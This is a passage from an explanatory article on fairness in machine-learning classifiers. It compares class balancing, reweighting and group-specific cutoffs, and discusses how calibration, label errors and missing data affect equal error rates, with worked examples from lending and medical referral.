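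These studies don't measure calibration separately for protected groups, so they support the argument about groups only indirectly. The closest direct evidence concerns a different technique. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examines networks trained to represent the groups alike within each class. On datasets including Adult and COMPAS, the gap between the groups' calibration intercepts was at least as large as under ordinary training.

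### Moving the cutoff instead

If the aim is only to find more positives, lowering the cutoff has much the same effect as balancing and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study, models trained without balancing found about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones at a cutoff of 0.5. Either balancing the data or lowering the cutoff to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, changed these figures to about 70% and 75%. Intharah and colleagues found that, with random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned cutoff raised the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates by about 0.04 more than SMOTE did.

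The probabilities predicted by resampled models can also be corrected. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for random copying and deletion of training examples that greatly improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients. They consider resampling hard to justify when the goal is calibrated predictions.

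Equalising error rates usually requires a different cutoff for each group. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared two approaches, using separate cutoffs with the original data and applying SMOTE separately within each group. For logistic regression on the credit card default dataset, balanced accuracy was 0.687 with separate cutoffs and 0.650 with SMOTE. In the group where the model did worse, the figures were 0.683 and 0.643.

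Part of this advantage may come from tuning the cutoff at all, rather than from tuning it separately for each group, because Gittlin didn't include a single tuned cutoff for everyone. Separate cutoffs weren't always better for the worse-off group. On Adult, with groups defined by race, SMOTE gave that group a higher balanced accuracy than separate cutoffs did for three of the seven types of model. The study maximised balanced accuracy, so it doesn't show which method comes closer to equalised odds.

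Using a separate cutoff for each group requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. An organisation may not have this information, and rules requiring equal treatment may forbid using it. Balancing needs group membership only in the training data, provided the features within each class are similar enough across groups for one shared rule to work.

This matters when other features reveal the group, as in the shopping-habit example. Changing a shared cutoff would leave a gap because the habit would still affect everyone's score. Ratio balance closes the gap without giving the classifier anyone's group. But the organisation can't then restore calibration within groups, because the correction requires knowing each person's group.

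### Three ways to get a base rate of 20%

So far, the lower base rate in group b has been real, and balancing has removed correct information. But a recorded base rate of 20% can also come from missing people or wrong labels. Take 1,000 members of group b:

| Cause of the low base rate | Actual positives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 200 | 200 | 800 |
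| Three-quarters of positives missing from the sample | 500 | 125 | 500 |
| 300 positives wrongly labelled negative | 500 | 200 | 800 |

Balancing can correct training data that is missing positives. In the worked example, giving each remaining positive a weight of 4 restores the original 500. If the missing positives were lost at random, the remaining ones have the right mix of features, so the likelihood ratios are also right. Balancing then raises accuracy in group b from 0.79 to 0.84 and makes the group's predicted probabilities correct. Fairness and accuracy improve together because the classifier trained without balancing had learned the wrong base rate.

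The weights must restore the true base rate, which may not be 50%. If only group b is missing positives and both groups have the same true base rate, giving group b the other group's class ratio is enough. If the true base rates differ, the developer needs an outside estimate.

Weighting can't make up for kinds of people who are missing from the data altogether. Suppose the sample contains only the quarter of group b's positives with the highest x, all above 1.67. Balancing gives these people four times the weight, but the best classifier for the weighted data still labels everyone in group b with a lower x negative, so it misses three-quarters of the group's positives. Lenders face a related problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and those applicants are missing from the data because of their features, not at random.

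Reweighting can't correct wrong labels. After balancing, 37.5% of the weight on group b's recorded negatives still belongs to actual positives. Even if the errors are random among positives, the balanced model's scores in group b can't exceed 0.73, even when the outcome is certain. Balancing the ratios at a recorded base rate of 0.35 puts the cutoff at 0.31 in group a and 0.67 in group b, so the actual true positive rates are 0.76 in group a and 0.63 in group b.

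A partial exception occurs when the two classes are the same size in each group and label errors are random. The best cutoff is then 0 in both groups, and the actual error rates are equal. But a developer who checks this classifier against the recorded labels will see a false positive rate of 0.16 in group a and 0.41 in group b, and would reject the classifier even though it is fair, because many of the apparent false positives in group b are really positive.

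The exception no longer holds if the errors depend on the features. Suppose only 40% of group b's actual positives are recorded as positive, and they are the ones with the highest x. A classifier that learns this pattern will find no more than those 40%, whatever the class weights, unless it also flags people who are consistently recorded as negative. Using healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, as in the earlier hospital example, can create such errors.

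The three training sets can look alike, so telling them apart takes outside evidence. Re-examining 100 random recorded negatives from group b would reveal about 38 actual positives if the labels were wrong, and almost none otherwise. Comparing the recorded base rate with an independent estimate for the whole group would then help distinguish a real difference from missing positives.

### Injecting bias on purpose

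Akpinar and colleagues built a simulation in which they knew the best classifier before adding bias to the training data. The minority made up 20% of the population, and the best classifier labelled about half of each group positive. They then deleted some of the minority's positives and fitted a logistic regression constrained to satisfy equalised odds. The results bear on balancing only by analogy, because the constraint applies to the model and does not resample the data, though both methods are meant to undo a difference between groups in the data.

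The experiment tested Blum and Stangl's theorem that this constraint recovers the best classifier when true base rates are equal and data are plentiful. The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better when the bias had removed 20% or less of the minority's positives. Even a suitable remedy can therefore make a classifier worse when the bias is mild and the dataset is small.

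The equalised odds constraint failed when the true base rates differed. With a base rate of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the model agreed with the best classifier on only 42.3% of minority cases. The best classifier violates equalised odds on such data, so a model forced to satisfy equalised odds must make different predictions.

Unequal labelling errors caused the same kind of failure. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the records have the wrong label for 40% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Measured against those records, a perfect classifier appears to have a true positive rate of 60% in the majority and 80% in the minority. Forcing these apparent rates to match makes the predictions worse. In the experiment, predictions for the minority agreed less with those of the best classifier as the difference in labelling errors grew.

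Deleting 99% of the minority members of both classes kept the class ratio correct but left too few examples of the group. The constrained model then agreed with the best classifier on only 69.4% of minority cases.

### Equal error rates or accurate risks

Even when the base-rate difference is real, people disagree about whether a classifier should use it. In lending, the case for equal error rates is strongest from the viewpoint of applicants who would repay. If the positive class in the worked example is repaying a loan (though a 20% repayment rate is unrealistically low), the untreated classifier refuses 38% of the applicants in group b who would repay, and 16% of those in group a. Those in group b are refused more often merely because other members of their group default more often. Balancing reduces their refusal rate to 16% as well.

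Calibrated scores matter because approving more applicants can also lead to more defaults. For every 1,000 applicants from group b, the balanced classifier grants loans to 44 more people who repay and 91 more who default. The defaults harm borrowers as well as the lender. A lender who uses the score to set interest rates will also misprice loans to group b. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) argues that a probability should mean the same thing in every group.

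This argument assumes that the recorded repayment rates are right. If group b's low rate comes from missing or mislabelled repayers, a lender that calibrates to it gets inaccurate risk estimates and needlessly refuses reliable applicants. If the rate is right, the lender can still decide that equal treatment of reliable applicants is worth the additional defaults. It can estimate how many to expect by keeping the calibrated scores and setting a separate cutoff for each group, where the law allows it.

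In medicine, the predicted probability itself often guides treatment. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If a disease affects 1% of patients and the model was trained on balanced data, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.1%. Using the same cutoff would then mean accepting almost 900 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. After counting the harm of unnecessary treatment in their tumour data, they found that using models trained on balanced data was worse than treating nobody at cutoffs of 30% or higher.

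A referral rule with equal error rates across groups can also prioritise patients in an order that a doctor would find hard to defend. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 8% of another, the test works equally well in both, and the clinic refers anyone with a likelihood ratio above 10 for a biopsy. The error rates are equal, but the clinic refers patients from the first group once their risk reaches 17% and patients from the second only at 47%. A patient from the first group with a 20% risk is therefore referred, while a patient from the second with a 40% risk is not.

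A shared risk cutoff of 10% avoids this, but it misses a larger share of cases in the group where the disease is rarer. This may be unacceptable for an initial screening test, where a missed case is dangerous and a false alarm leads only to another check. That group's recorded rate of 2% may also be too low if its members have had less access to diagnosis. A score calibrated to the recorded rate would then underestimate their risk. To find out whether the rate is too low, the clinic would need to test a random sample of people without a diagnosis.
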